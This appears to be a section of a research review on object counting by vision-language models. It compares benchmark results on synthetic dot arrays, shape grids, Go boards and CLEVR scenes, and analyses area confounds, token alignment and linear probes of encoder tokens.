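The table shows results for the 50 images that all nine models saw. It also gives each model's exact-counting range with a 95% confidence interval. This range is the largest number up to which the model's smoothed accuracy curve stays at or above 80%.

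| Model | Exact accuracy | Exact-counting range |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 150 (100–200) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 150 (50–200) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 20 (6–50) |
| Grok 4.20 | 66% | 3 (3–20) |
| Grok 4.5 | 54% | 6 (6–15) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52% | 6 (6–7) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48% | 7 (6–9) |
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 7 (3–12) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36% | 7 (4–9) |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored above 80% at 60 discs, so Jia and colleagues drew 30 more images with 80 to 200 discs. Both models scored above 80% at 150 discs but not at 200.

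Some of the ranges are very uncertain. For arrays of up to 60 discs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and the two Grok models were given only four images at each number tested, so one mistake lowers the accuracy at that number to 75%. Grok 4.20 has the shortest range, but it got more of the shared images right than either Qwen model.

The comparison also mixes models that reason before answering with models that don't. The prompt asked for only a number, but Gemini 3.7 Flash produced a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens before its answer, and 3,146 for images of 150 discs. The Qwen models produced none. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5 mini fell from 58% to 38% on the full set, and its range shrank from 7 to 2. Jia and colleagues could not turn reasoning off for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so its results don't measure how many discs it can count in a single pass.

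On plain discs, the best of these models count exactly to well past 100 if they can reason first, while the open-weight Qwen3-VL models become unreliable above six or seven. Photographs are harder for all of them. On 100 photographs from the FSC-147 dataset, each with 8 to 80 objects, exact accuracy ranged from 11% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 52% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Even the two strongest Gemini models had an exact accuracy of only about 20% when there were more than 60 objects.

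A regular layout offers a shortcut, since a model could count the rows and columns and multiply. To test for this, Jia and colleagues drew 60 control images with square lattices rotated by 20 to 40 degrees, hexagonal lattices, or square lattices with about a quarter of the places empty. They compared these with regular and random layouts of the same 12 to 50 discs, using 20 images per layout:

| Model | Regular | Random | Rotated | Hexagonal | With gaps |
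|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45% | 45% | 35% | 35% | 15% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40% | 40% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35% | 25% | 10% | 25% | 35% |

Models showed no clear advantage on regular layouts over random ones, so there is little sign that they multiply rows by columns. When Flash-Lite could place numbered tags on the discs and look at the result, its accuracy rose to 85% on regular layouts and 55% on random ones. It also reached 85% on hexagonal lattices and 90% on those with gaps, where multiplying would give the wrong answer, but only 30% on rotated lattices. Jia and colleagues conclude that Flash-Lite benefits from an orderly path through the discs. Tagging did not help most of the other models, and it lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the 50 shared images from 48% to 18%.

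DotArrays varies the layout of the discs but keeps their size fixed. In the main set, total area and total contour are therefore exactly proportional to number in all three layouts, and no part of the collection holds total area constant. A probe trained on these images could succeed by measuring area instead of number, though this matters little for comparing the models' answers.

### Object size after resizing

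A dot's width in pixels matters less than its width relative to the image tokens, which depends on how each model resizes the image and divides it up. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 × 336 pixels and makes one token per 14-pixel patch. Qwen3-VL keeps roughly the original size and makes one token per 32 × 32 pixels. The same object can therefore be larger than a token in one model and much smaller in another:

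| Image set | Model | Object width at the model's input | Width relative to a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumerosityVLM, baseline | CLIP | 11 pixels | 0.34 |
| NumerosityVLM, baseline | LLaVA-1.5 | 16 pixels | 1.2 |
| NumerosityVLM, baseline | Qwen3-VL | 50 pixels | 1.6 |
| SynDot | LLaVA-1.5 | 8 pixels | 0.57 |
| SynDot | Qwen2.5-VL | 8 pixels | 0.29 |
| SynDot | Qwen3-VL | about 8 pixels | 0.25 |
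| DotArrays, main set | Qwen3-VL | 28 pixels | 0.88 |
| DotArrays, small discs | Qwen3-VL | 12 pixels | 0.38 |

The version of CLIP that Fu and colleagues tested divides each image into only 49 patches, so an image with 100 objects has an average of about two per patch.

The alignment of dots with a model's image tokens matters as well as their size. SynDot's cells match the tokens of Qwen2.5-VL, which merges four 14-pixel patches into one token 28 pixels wide, so each dot lies in the middle of its own token. LLaVA-1.5 doesn't merge patches, so four tokens meet at the centre of each cell and every dot is split into quarters. Qwen3-VL needs image sides that are multiples of 32, so it rescales the canvas to 320 or 352 pixels. Each row of twelve cells then spans ten or eleven tokens, so some dots straddle a boundary while others share a token with a neighbour. This may be why Qwen3-VL-8B does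 slightly worse than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B on SynDot but much better on SynPoly and SynReal.

A model can fail completely at counting very small objects. *Do You See Me* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on images of plain rectangles. When two to seven rectangles were shown at about half the width of a patch, the model never counted them correctly, though it usually did when they were much larger. Some models can still count objects narrower than a patch. Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts 76% of SynDot images correctly, although the dots are also about half as wide as a patch. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right on all twelve DotArrays images with small discs. Qwen3-VL-32B was wrong on all twelve, but they contained 20 to 60 discs, more than it can count at any disc size.

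Higher resolution helps less when errors are not caused by a lack of detail. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked counting questions about altered versions of familiar things. Widening the images from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised average accuracy only from 15.43% to 18.28%, and the paper attributes the failures to memorised knowledge that overrides what is in the picture.

Alghisi and colleagues used one resolution, 672 × 672 pixels, for all their experiments because image and object size may affect accuracy. Models that don't accept that size still resize the image, so the size of the dots may still differ between models. Reporting an object's width in tokens for each model would be more informative.

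### Listed options and exact counts

The answer options in NumerosityVLM are far apart, so a rough estimate is often enough. If a model's estimates follow Weber's law with a Weber fraction of 0.15, its estimates for an image of 46 objects scatter around 46 with a standard deviation of 6.9. The neighbouring options are 29 and 74, so any estimate between 37.5 and 60 is closest to the correct option, and about 87% of estimates fall in that interval. If the model has to state the exact count instead, only the roughly 6% of estimates between 45.5 and 46.5 round to the correct answer.

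In Che and colleagues' results, accepting answers within one dot of the correct count raises accuracy. For images of 11 to 20 dots, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the exact count 35.00% of the time but was within one dot 80.02% of the time. For 21 to 30 dots, the figures were 10.42% and 32.37%. Hou, Mi and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models with specialised counting networks and similarly found that most of the vision-language models can count approximately.

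This largely explains the gap between 84% and 10% at the start of this section, although the images differ too. Fu and colleagues tried asking for the count without options, but some replies were cut off before they reached a number, so all their scores come from multiple-choice questions. Alghisi and colleagues also list the possible answers in their prompt.

Giving models a list of answer options also helps outside counting. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) found that asking open-ended questions lowered accuracy by 12 to 28 points, and removing the list of options had the largest effect. Some of that loss may come from answers that describe a plant disease correctly without using the dataset's name for it. Counts don't have this problem, so the agricultural figures are only a loose guide to counting.

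Yes-or-no questions reveal a model's uncertainty. Che and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B an image and asked whether it contained $K$ objects, for every $K$ from 0 to 100. For a few clearly visible umbrellas, the model answered yes only within a narrow band of numbers. In harder scenes, the band became wider and patchy, so the model accepted several incompatible counts for the same image.

Even the wording of an open question affects accuracy. When Jia and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning instead of a bare number, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the 50 shared dot images fell from 52% to 22%, and its mean absolute error rose from 5.0 to 71.5. The same change raised Flash-Lite's accuracy from 36% to 58%.

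A probe trained on NumerosityVLM's twelve numbers has to distinguish 46 from values such as 29 and 74, but not from 45 or 47. Its accuracy can therefore be compared with the model's multiple-choice score, but not with the model's accuracy at stating an exact count.

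## Object grids and CLEVR-style scenes

In most dot arrays, the dots are at random positions, so two images rarely have a dot in the same spot. A grid limits objects to a fixed set of cells, with at most one object per cell. Researchers can then label every cell as full or empty, and if each cell covers exactly one image token, the labels also apply to the tokens.

A grid also makes it easy to draw pairs of images that differ by one object. For example, one image can have shapes in four cells, and the other can have the same four shapes plus a fifth in another cell. Nothing else changes, so the fifth shape must cause any difference in the model's activations. These pairs suit activation patching, but the fifth shape also increases the total area and total contour. A third image, with only the original four shapes but one of them enlarged by the area of the fifth, would show how much of the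 difference comes from area alone.

### The CIVET sets

CIVET is a framework for generating images of simple shapes with properties the researcher specifies. Alghisi and colleagues used it to draw shapes on a 9 × 9 grid with a black background. They began with 81 images of one object, one for each cell. They then added objects to each image one at a time, up to nine, which produced 81 sequences of nine images, or 729 layouts. Each layout appears in 24 versions, one for each combination of four shapes and six colours, so the set has 17,496 images.

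Every count, shape and colour is equally common in this set, but the objects don't vary in size, so for each shape the total area is proportional to the count. Each grid cell is about 75 pixels wide, or 2.7 of Qwen2-VL's 28-pixel image tokens, so token boundaries cut through shapes differently from one cell to the next.

An image of nine objects shares eight of them with the previous image in its chain, and each layout appears in 24 versions. If a researcher splits the pooled versions at random, almost every test layout will also appear in the training images, and the probe may rely on layout instead of number. Assigning each whole chain, with all its versions, to either the training set or the test set avoids this.

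Alghisi and colleagues tested seven models and first checked that they could name the shapes and colours. Every model scored at least 91%, so recognition is unlikely to explain many of the counting errors. Five of the models generate text; for the other two, CLIP and CoCa, their answer was the option that best matched the image. Guessing would score 11.1%.

The table gives accuracy for all shapes together and for each shape. The last two columns come from separate sets of two to nine objects, which either form a tight cluster or lie at least three cells apart.

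| Model | All shapes | Circles | Squares | Triangles | Stars | Clustered | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 75.6% | 59.8% | 77.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5% | 74.1% | 60.6% | 72.0% | 63.2% | 73.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7% | 67.8% | 54.6% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 65.3% | 62.6% |
| InternVL3 | 52.3% | 56.7% | 35.4% | 61.3% | 55.8% | 66.9% | 55.1% |
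| CoCa | 48.2% | 56.4% | 37.8% | 50.8% | 47.6% | 66.5% | 61.1% |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7% | 52.3% | 44.4% | 40.8% | 45.2% | 57.3% | 44.1% |
| CLIP | 20.5% | 22.8% | 25.7% | 6.7% | 26.9% | 25.1% | 27.5% |

Shape affects accuracy much more than colour does. The standard deviation across colours is at most 3.2 points for any model, compared with up to 11.5 across shapes. Squares are the hardest shape for four of the seven models, and InternVL3 scores 26 points lower on squares than on triangles. PaliGemma 2 is the least sensitive to shape. Alghisi and colleagues suggest this may be because its training data included TallyQA, a set of counting questions about photographs.

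PaliGemma 2 has a mean absolute error of 0.27, or about one object per wrong answer. CoCa is right more than twice as often as CLIP, but its wrong answers are off by about four objects on average, compared with less than three for CLIP.

The list of answer options also distorted the results. With the list, the models that generate text did better on images of nine objects than on images of six, seven or eight, although larger counts should be harder. When Alghisi and colleagues removed the list, accuracy fell steadily as the count rose. Removing it also raised the overall accuracy of PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3 by about four points.

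Five of the seven models did better on clustered objects than on scattered ones, although LLaVA-OneVision's advantage was under one point. PaliGemma 2 did much better on scattered objects. Alghisi and colleagues had expected clustering to hurt, because several objects might end up in the same patch. To explain why it helped most models, they suggest that scattered objects force a model to combine information from distant parts of the image.

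Familiar patterns could also explain the advantage of clusters. Nine objects packed as tightly as possible always form a 3 × 3 block, which fits into a 9 × 9 grid in 49 places. The clustered set has 49 layouts for each count, so all its images of nine objects show the same block in different places. A model could learn to recognise the block, much as people recognise the five on a die, without registering nine separate objects.

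### Adding distractors

Alghisi and colleagues added distractors to images of large magenta circles to test whether models count only the objects they are asked about. Each image has one, five or nine distractors of a single type: small red stars, large red stars, large magenta stars or large red circles. Each combination appears with three different placements of the distractors, giving 26,244 images in total. The columns for one and nine distractors average over the four types, and the columns for each type average over the three numbers of distractors.

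| Model | No distractors | One | Nine | Small red stars | Large red circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 76.5% | 70.0% | 55.7% | 66.7% | 56.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 73.7% | 60.7% | 40.8% | 58.0% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 73.3% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 43.7% | 45.5% |
| InternVL3 | 60.8% | 61.7% | 66.8% | 68.3% | 58.6% |
| CoCa | 58.7% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 23.9% | 9.8% |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 53.6% | 37.0% | 32.7% | 38.6% | 30.4% |
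| CLIP | 18.0% | 16.0% | 15.9% | 17.5% | 14.1% |

Adding distractors to images of large magenta circles lowered accuracy. On average, it fell by 14 points with small red stars, which differ from the targets in shape, size and colour, by 19 points with large magenta stars, which differ only in shape, and by 23 points with large red circles, which differ only in colour. Accuracy fell further as the number of distractors grew.

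Not every model follows this pattern. Qwen2-VL's score fell 28 points with a single distractor and did not change with further ones. Small red stars lowered it slightly more than large red circles did. InternVL3 improved with more distractors. Alghisi and colleagues suggest that its training data may have included more crowded scenes.

These scores don't show whether the models counted the distractors or merely became less precise. CoCa scored slightly below chance with nine distractors, which would fit a model that counts the distractors. Every image in that condition has at least ten objects, so a model that counted everything would find no matching option. The direction of the errors with one distractor would be better evidence, since a model that counted everything would usually answer one too high.

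### Go boards

Pang and colleagues sized each stone on their Go boards to match the image patch represented by one of the vectors they wanted to probe. For their own small model, they drew 14 × 14 pixel stones on a 19 × 19 board, which gives 361 image tokens, one for each point. For Qwen3-VL-32B, they drew up to 20 black stones of 32 × 32 pixels on a 6 × 6 board. They chose the smaller board because it was near the limit of what that model could count.

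Every board has a counterpart in text. The small model also learned to count a particular letter in strings of 361 characters, one for each point on the large board, so the researchers could compare counting in images and text over the same number of positions. They generated 8,192 training examples for each number.

The boards also contain white stones, which the model must ignore. The numbers of white and black stones differ by up to 30 on the large board and up to 5 on the small one. Without the white stones, the total area the stones cover would give the count exactly. But a large board with 60 stones may have anywhere from 15 to 45 black ones, so a model that always gives the exact count can't be relying on total foreground area.

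The number of black stones still correlates with total foreground, though less strongly, because boards with more black stones also tend to have more white ones. If the number of white stones is spread evenly over its permitted range, the correlation between the number of black stones and the total number of stones is about 0.85 on the large training boards and above 0.95 on the small ones. A small board has only 36 points, so one with 20 black stones has room for at most 16 white ones and is almost full. Total foreground would therefore give quite a good rough estimate of the number of black stones.

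In the CIVET sets, the number of distractors doesn't depend on the number of targets. With large red circles as distractors, the correlation between the number of targets and total foreground area is only 0.62. Choosing the number of white stones independently would weaken this correlation on Go boards too.

Every black stone is the same size, so 40 black stones cover exactly twice as much of the board as 20, however many white stones surround them. A network could therefore get the count by measuring black area alone. Varying the size of the stones would weaken this cue, but the stones would no longer match the tokens. Designers have to choose between a neat label for each token and control over total area, unless they use stones of different sizes that each fit within one token.

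### Varied colours and shapes

El-Shangiti and colleagues varied the objects themselves. They drew circles, squares and triangles on a white 512 × 512 pixel canvas, using a shuffled grid and ten colours. The objects in an image have either one colour or several, and either one shape or several, which gives four sets. Each set has 130 images for every count from one to nine. The table shows the models' accuracy on the test images without any correction or intervention.

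| Objects in each image | InternVL2-1B | InternVL2-4B | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour, one shape | 23.65% | 39.74% | 69.80% | 90.60% |
| Several colours, one shape | 29.77% | 39.89% | 71.94% | 92.31% |
| One colour, several shapes | 24.22% | 43.02% | 61.40% | 66.95% |
| Several colours, several shapes | 26.50% | 34.62% | 71.51% | 79.34% |

Mixing shapes lowers Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 24 points when all objects have the same colour, and by 13 points when the colours vary. The model scores 67% on same-coloured mixed shapes, lower than its 80% on CountBench photographs, from which El-Shangiti and colleagues removed images of more than nine objects. Qwen3-VL-2B loses eight points when same-coloured objects vary in shape, but mixing shapes has no consistent effect on the InternVL2 models. With 234 test images per set, differences of a few points may be due to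 chance.

As in SynPoly, mixed shapes make total area a less reliable guide to number. If Qwen3-VL-8B relies partly on area, this could explain some of the drop. Alternatively, the word "objects" in the question may be less clear when an image shows different kinds of shape. The four sets can't distinguish between these explanations, but redrawing the mixed shapes with equal areas would test the first.

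Varying the objects' colours raises Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 12 points when their shapes also vary. The gain would fit with models confusing the features of similar objects, but mixed shapes should then help too. When colours vary, the number of colours also becomes a cue to the number of objects.

*Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) uses the same three shapes but includes up to 20 objects per image, with one, two or three types of shape. It reports significant failures even on these simple images.

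### Backgrounds, textures and prompts

*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* keeps the objects in the same positions, which don't form a grid, and changes one visual property at a time. The researchers began with 50 images of black circles on white, with up to 50 circles per image and equal numbers of images in each range of ten. They then changed the shape, colour or texture of the objects, or the colour or texture of the background.

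The researchers report the mean relative error, which is the size of each error divided by the true count, averaged over all images. Answering 36 for 40 objects gives a relative error of 0.1. The table shows the mean relative error for some versions when the prompt named the objects' colour.

| Version | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-9B | Kimi-VL-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue background | 0.129 | 0.134 | 0.075 |
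| Background of diagonal stripes | 0.249 | 0.147 | 0.071 |
| Background of bubbles | 0.264 | 0.300 | 0.204 |
| Green objects | 0.097 | 0.085 | 0.066 |
| Objects with diagonal stripes | 0.270 | 0.150 | 0.060 |
| Multicoloured objects | 0.362 | 0.223 | 0.308 |
| Cross-hatched objects | 0.652 | 0.362 | 0.700 |

The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but its figures for textures look unreliable. For six textures, the paper gives exactly the same error whether the texture is on the objects or the background, which suggests a copying mistake.

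Complex textures generally increased errors. Diagonal stripes roughly doubled the error of Qwen2.5-VL-7B but did not affect Kimi-VL-A3B. Cross-hatched objects were difficult for all the models. The result for multicoloured objects is harder to interpret because the prompt template produced the phrase "multicolor color objects".

Some of the errors on textured backgrounds come from the wording of the question. The researchers found that models counted the bubbles in the background when the simplest prompt asked for the number of distinct objects. Naming the colour of the objects to be counted reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error on these backgrounds from 0.638 to 0.205 and Kimi-VL-A3B's from 0.452 to 0.097.

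More detailed prompts had the opposite effect when the objects themselves were textured. A prompt that named pattern, colour and shape lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy from 24.0% to 13.2% and InternVL3-9B's from 25.4% to 17.8%. The researchers attribute this to the load of combining several features. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also gave fewer exact answers, with accuracy falling from 17.2% to 9.6%, but its answers were closer on average, with relative error falling from 0.543 to 0.324.

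Errors also grew with the number of objects in every version. On plain coloured backgrounds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's relative error rose from 0.039 for fewer than ten objects to 0.451 for 40 to 50. Under Weber's law, the relative error would stay about the same.

Reasoning before answering did not solve the problem. A Qwen3 reasoning model often got stuck in endless reasoning when an image had more than ten objects. On coloured backgrounds, 635 of its 720 replies to these images contained no usable answer. The reasoning version of Kimi-VL-A3B nearly always gave an answer, but its relative error on the same images was 0.424, compared with 0.128 for the ordinary version.

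Textured backgrounds also change the covariates by adding edges and dark pixels unrelated to the number of objects, so the total amount of edge is no longer close to zero when there are few objects. But a fixed pattern adds nearly the same amount to every image, and a linear probe can subtract a constant. Edges become a poor cue to number only if the pattern varies between images with the same number of objects.

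### CLEVR's three-dimensional scenes

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains 100,000 scenes rendered in the 3D program Blender. Unlike flat shapes, the objects in these scenes can hide one another, and their apparent size depends on where they are. Johnson and colleagues designed the dataset before current vision-language models existed, to test whether systems that answer questions about images can reason about them. Counting is one of the skills it covers.

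Each scene has three to ten objects on a plain ground. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, in one of two sizes, eight colours and two materials, shiny metal or matte rubber. That makes 96 kinds of object. The program places the objects at random, rejects positions where they would intersect, and makes sure each is at least partly visible. It also shifts the lights and camera slightly between scenes, and records the exact position and attributes of every object.

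Most of the counting questions concern only some of the objects, as in "How many objects are either small cylinders or metal things?" The other objects act as distractors. Johnson and colleagues also selected the questions so that the possible answers are about equally common within each family of similar questions.

Three-dimensional rendering affects area and density in several ways:

- **Perspective:** an object half as far away again covers less than half the area in the image. Distant objects also appear closer together, so density in the image differs from density on the ground.
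- **Occlusion:** an object in front hides part of the one behind. Crowded scenes have more of this overlap, so visible area grows more slowly than number.
- **Shadow:** each object darkens part of the ground. The total area of shadow therefore also tends to rise with number, and its size and position depend on the lights.

These effects weaken the link between number and total area but don't remove it. If a large object covered four times as much of the image as a small one, and both sizes were equally common, number and total area would still correlate at 0.83 across scenes of three to ten objects, before accounting for perspective and occlusion. A probe for the total number of objects in CLEVR scenes therefore needs the same checks as one for dots. A question about a subset is less affected, because two metal objects may appear in a scene of three or ten.

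Rendered scenes also make worse pairs than grids do. Removing a cube also removes its shadow and its reflection in nearby metal objects, and may reveal an object behind it. Activations can then differ at many image tokens besides those that covered the cube. Researchers could avoid most of these side effects by rendering their own pairs with the code from the *CLEVR* website, using matte objects set well apart and keeping the lights and camera the same.

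### Counting in rendered scenes

Later work uses CLEVR and similar scenes to test vision-language models. *NePTune* (2025) includes CLEVR in its evaluation and separates counting questions from questions that compare two counts, such as whether there are more spheres than cubes. A model may answer "How many red metallic objects are there?" incorrectly because it misjudged a material rather than because it miscounted. *NePTune* also puts questions about colour and material in their own category, and scores on these questions can help distinguish the two kinds of error.

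Like CLEVR's subset questions, the per-colour probes in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* have the advantage that the total area of all objects is not enough to give the answer. The area covered by one colour may still be informative.

Occlusion can also be the main difficulty. *CAPTURe* (2025) tests vision-language models on counting occluded objects. *ESI-Bench* (2026) places small household objects behind furniture in a simulated room. An agent first sees the room from a height of about 1.25 metres and may need to move to find them all. The correct answer is the number of objects placed in the room, and the model chooses from four options.

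The true count in such a room is a poor target for a probe on the first view. If two of five cups are completely hidden behind a sofa, the image cannot reveal that there are five. A probe would have to predict the number of visible objects, which the program would need to record for each view. CLEVR partly avoids this problem because every object is at least partly visible, although a model may still fail to detect a narrow sliver of a cylinder.

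The table compares the designs by what they control and which cues still rise with number.

| Image set | Number of objects | Positions | Object size | Properties varied | Cues that still rise with number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET, targets only | 1–9 | 9 × 9 grid, same layouts in all versions | Fixed | Shape and colour | Total area, total contour |
| CIVET, with distractors | 1–9 targets | Same layouts as above | Fixed for targets | Type, number and position of distractors | Area of the targets; total foreground, loosely |
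| Go boards, 19 × 19 | 0–120 black stones | One stone per token | Fixed | Number of white stones | Black area; total foreground, fairly closely |
| Go boards, 6 × 6 | 0–20 black stones | One stone per token | Fixed | Number of white stones, within narrow limits | Black area; total foreground, very closely |
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | 1–9 | Shuffled grid | Fixed | One or several colours and shapes | Total area; number of colours, where colours vary |
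| *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* | 0–50 | Same positions in all versions | Not varied deliberately | Shape, colour, texture, background and prompt | Total area, density |
| CLEVR | 3–10 | Random, without intersections | Two sizes, changed by perspective | Shape, colour, material, lights and camera | Visible area, shadow and occlusion, on average |

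## Object presence and total number in image tokens

A probe can recover the number of objects from a vision encoder's output even if the image tokens don't encode the total. The tokens may only mark which patches contain an object, and these marks can still produce a perfect count if something adds them up. The tokens may also record which patches belong to the same object, which matters when objects are larger than a patch. Or a single vector may hold the total.

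### Averaging turns presence into number

Researchers often average an image's tokens into one vector before probing, and the averaging itself makes number easy to decode. Suppose that $N$ of an image's $L$ tokens contain an object. In the simplest case, every token with an object is the same vector $o$, and every background token is the same vector $b$. The average is then

$$\bar{x} = \frac{N o + (L-N)\,b}{L} = b + \frac{N}{L}(o-b).$$

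Each extra object moves the average by the same step, $(o-b)/L$, along a straight line from $b$ towards $o$. A linear probe with weight vector $w = L(o-b)/\lVert o-b\rVert^2$ and constant $-w\cdot b$ therefore returns exactly $N$. A probe that treats each count as a category can use the same line by giving each count $i$ the score $ni - i^2/2$, where $n$ is the position along the line, measured in objects. The count closest to $n$ gets the highest score.

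The derivation requires only that $o$ and $b$ differ, which is true of any encoder that distinguishes objects from the background. This also holds for raw pixels when object size is fixed. A SynDot dot covers about 50 of the image's 112,896 pixels, so each extra dot lowers the average brightness by the same small amount, about 0.044% of the range from white to black.

If each object covers $k$ tokens instead of one, the average becomes $b + (Nk/L)(o-b)$. It now tracks the share of the image that the objects cover, which is total area. With total area constant, $Nk$ stays the same and this signal disappears. Tokens that contain an edge may have a vector of their own, however, and the average then also reflects total contour. For circles of equal size, total contour $C$ and total area give the number exactly:

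$$n = \frac{C^2}{4\pi\,\text{TA}}.$$

A nonlinear probe could therefore recover the count from an averaged vector regardless of dot size, even if no token represented more than part of a dot.

Real tokens also vary with their position and surroundings. If this variation is independent across tokens, and its standard deviation along the line from $b$ to $o$ is a fraction $s$ of the line's length, the estimate of $N$ has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{L}$. With 361 tokens and $s = 0.05$, that is 0.95 objects, so only about 40% of estimates would round to the correct count. Averaging noisy tokens can therefore give a good approximate count, but an exact count requires less noise in each token.

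The average depends on the proportion of tokens that contain objects, so adding a blank border to an image can test whether the tokens store a total. In Qwen3-VL, a canvas of 768 × 768 pixels gives 576 tokens, and a border that enlarges it to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels brings this to 1,024 tokens. If the tokens marked only presence, a probe trained on the smaller canvas would predict 5.6 for ten dots on the larger one. A probe that had found a stored total would still predict ten.

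The model could compute the same average itself. An attention head, the component that copies information between tokens, takes a weighted average of the tokens it attends to. A head that spread its weight evenly over the image would obtain $b + (N/L)(o-b)$, but one that attended only to tokens with objects would obtain $o$, which does not depend on the number of objects.

### The hidden number

Pang and colleagues classify each token first and add up the results afterwards. If $f(z_i)$ is 1 when their probe finds a black stone in the encoder's output $z_i$ for one point of the Go board, and 0 otherwise, the sum is what they call the hidden number:

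$$N_H = \sum_{i=1}^{L} f(z_i).$$

The "vision gap" is the difference between the hidden number and the true count, and the "language gap" is the difference between the hidden number and the model's answer.

The small model's encoder has only two layers and 32-dimensional tokens, but the vision gap was effectively zero up to 120 stones. Separate probes on each layer were 100% accurate on boards with 50 to 99 stones.

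Qwen3-VL-32B has much longer vectors, so the researchers first reduced them to 32 dimensions. They then fitted a linear regression that estimates whether a stone is present at each token, and summed the estimates. The probe's accuracy at the encoder's output was 99.37%, in line with its average vision gap of under 0.1 stones.

Pang and colleagues conclude that the encoder keeps a linearly separable representation of quantity. This goes further than the probe's results support, because the total comes from the summation in their formula. Whether one point holds a black stone does not depend on how many stones are elsewhere on the board, so the probe's success at 120 stones is less surprising than a network's success at an unseen count would be. The result does show that the tokens remain readable on crowded boards. This was not guaranteed, because the encoder's patches exchange information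 and crowding could have changed the tokens.

The white stones on the boards don't change this. In an average over tokens, $M$ white stones would add a term $(M/L)(v-b)$, where $v$ is the vector for a white stone. A linear probe can filter out this term as long as $v-b$ and $o-b$ point in different directions. The task is even easier for a probe on single tokens, because a black stone nearly fills its patch and is probably the darkest thing on the board. A brightness threshold on the raw patch might give the same total.

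Each stone has its own token, so marking which tokens contain a stone also distinguishes the stones from one another. With larger objects, the sum of these marks would no longer equal the number of objects. Objects in NumerosityVLM's baseline condition are 50 pixels wide, and Qwen3-VL's tokens are 32 pixels wide, so each object spans two or three tokens in each direction. The sum for ten objects could therefore be anywhere from about 40 to 90.

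A hidden number is also very sensitive to small errors. Suppose that a probe misclassifies each token with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, on a board with 361 points and 75 black stones:

| | Tokens | Expected errors | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points with a black stone | 75 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Other points | 286 | 2.86 | +2.86 |
| Whole board | 361 | 3.61 | +2.11 |

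The total averages 77.1, with a standard deviation of 1.9, and equals 75 on only about 12% of boards. False detections outnumber missed stones on average, because far more points lack a black stone than have one. The bias is worse on emptier boards. With five black stones, the average total would be 8.5.

To classify 95% of the large boards without any errors, a probe could misclassify only about one token in 7,000. Pang and colleagues' near-zero gap therefore implies that presence can be read from each token with almost no errors. The 6 × 6 boards allow a higher error rate per token because they have only 36 points. If Qwen3-VL's 99.37% is the accuracy per token, about 80% of these boards would have no errors.

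Classifying each token before adding also helps because it removes the token's noise, whereas averaging adds up the noise from all the tokens. With the noise assumed earlier, $s = 0.05$, a threshold halfway between $b$ and $o$ is ten standard deviations from each, so almost no token would be misclassified.

### Encoder probes on averaged tokens

At each stage of an encoder, Fu and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the margin between categories, to predict which of NumerosityVLM's twelve numbers an image showed. They did this separately for the global token, a summary vector that some encoders keep alongside the patches, and for the average of the remaining tokens.

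The probe could recover number from the averaged tokens from the early layers onward. The global token was uninformative at first but gradually caught up. By the end of the encoder, the probe could decode number in both the stronger and the weaker models. Fu and colleagues also varied the strength of the classifier's regularisation on one model and found a similar pattern.

These probes were trained on coloured dots of fixed size, so the total dot area increases with number. The derivation therefore predicts the early result from averaged tokens even if the encoder does not process number. An encoder's first step typically multiplies the pixels of each patch by a fixed matrix and adds a vector for the patch's position. Averaging the results is equivalent to averaging the patches first, so the averaged vector is a linear function of the average colours in the image. Each object category has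 one dot colour, and a weighted sum of the red, green and blue channels can generally give dots of all three colours the same weight.

In encoders with a dedicated global token, the token has a slow start because it begins as the same learned vector for every image. It can't carry any information about the dots until attention copies some in.

Fu and colleagues conclude that visual encoding is not the main source of the differences between models. Their probes show that weak models' encoders preserve a signal that rises with number. But if this signal is total area, a strong encoder and a weak one could do equally well on these probes and still differ in how well they separate objects.

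Other encoder probes mostly fit the averaging account. El-Shangiti and colleagues compared the average of the encoder's tokens with its last token, using images of one to nine objects of fixed size. The average gave better results on all four synthetic sets. They suggest that the information for counting is spread over the whole grid. But the last token usually represents the bottom-right corner, which is often background, so the average would do better even if tokens marked only whether an object was present. Their nonlinear probes often reached their best scores by the fifth or tenth encoder layer. In the Qwen3-VL models, scores for the true count then fell after the middle layers.

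El-Shangiti and colleagues also trained probes on the encoder to predict whether the model would answer wrongly. The probes scored well, but the researchers doubt the result. Models make more mistakes on crowded images, so a probe can predict errors by detecting crowding. The same problem affects any probe for number that has access to area or density.

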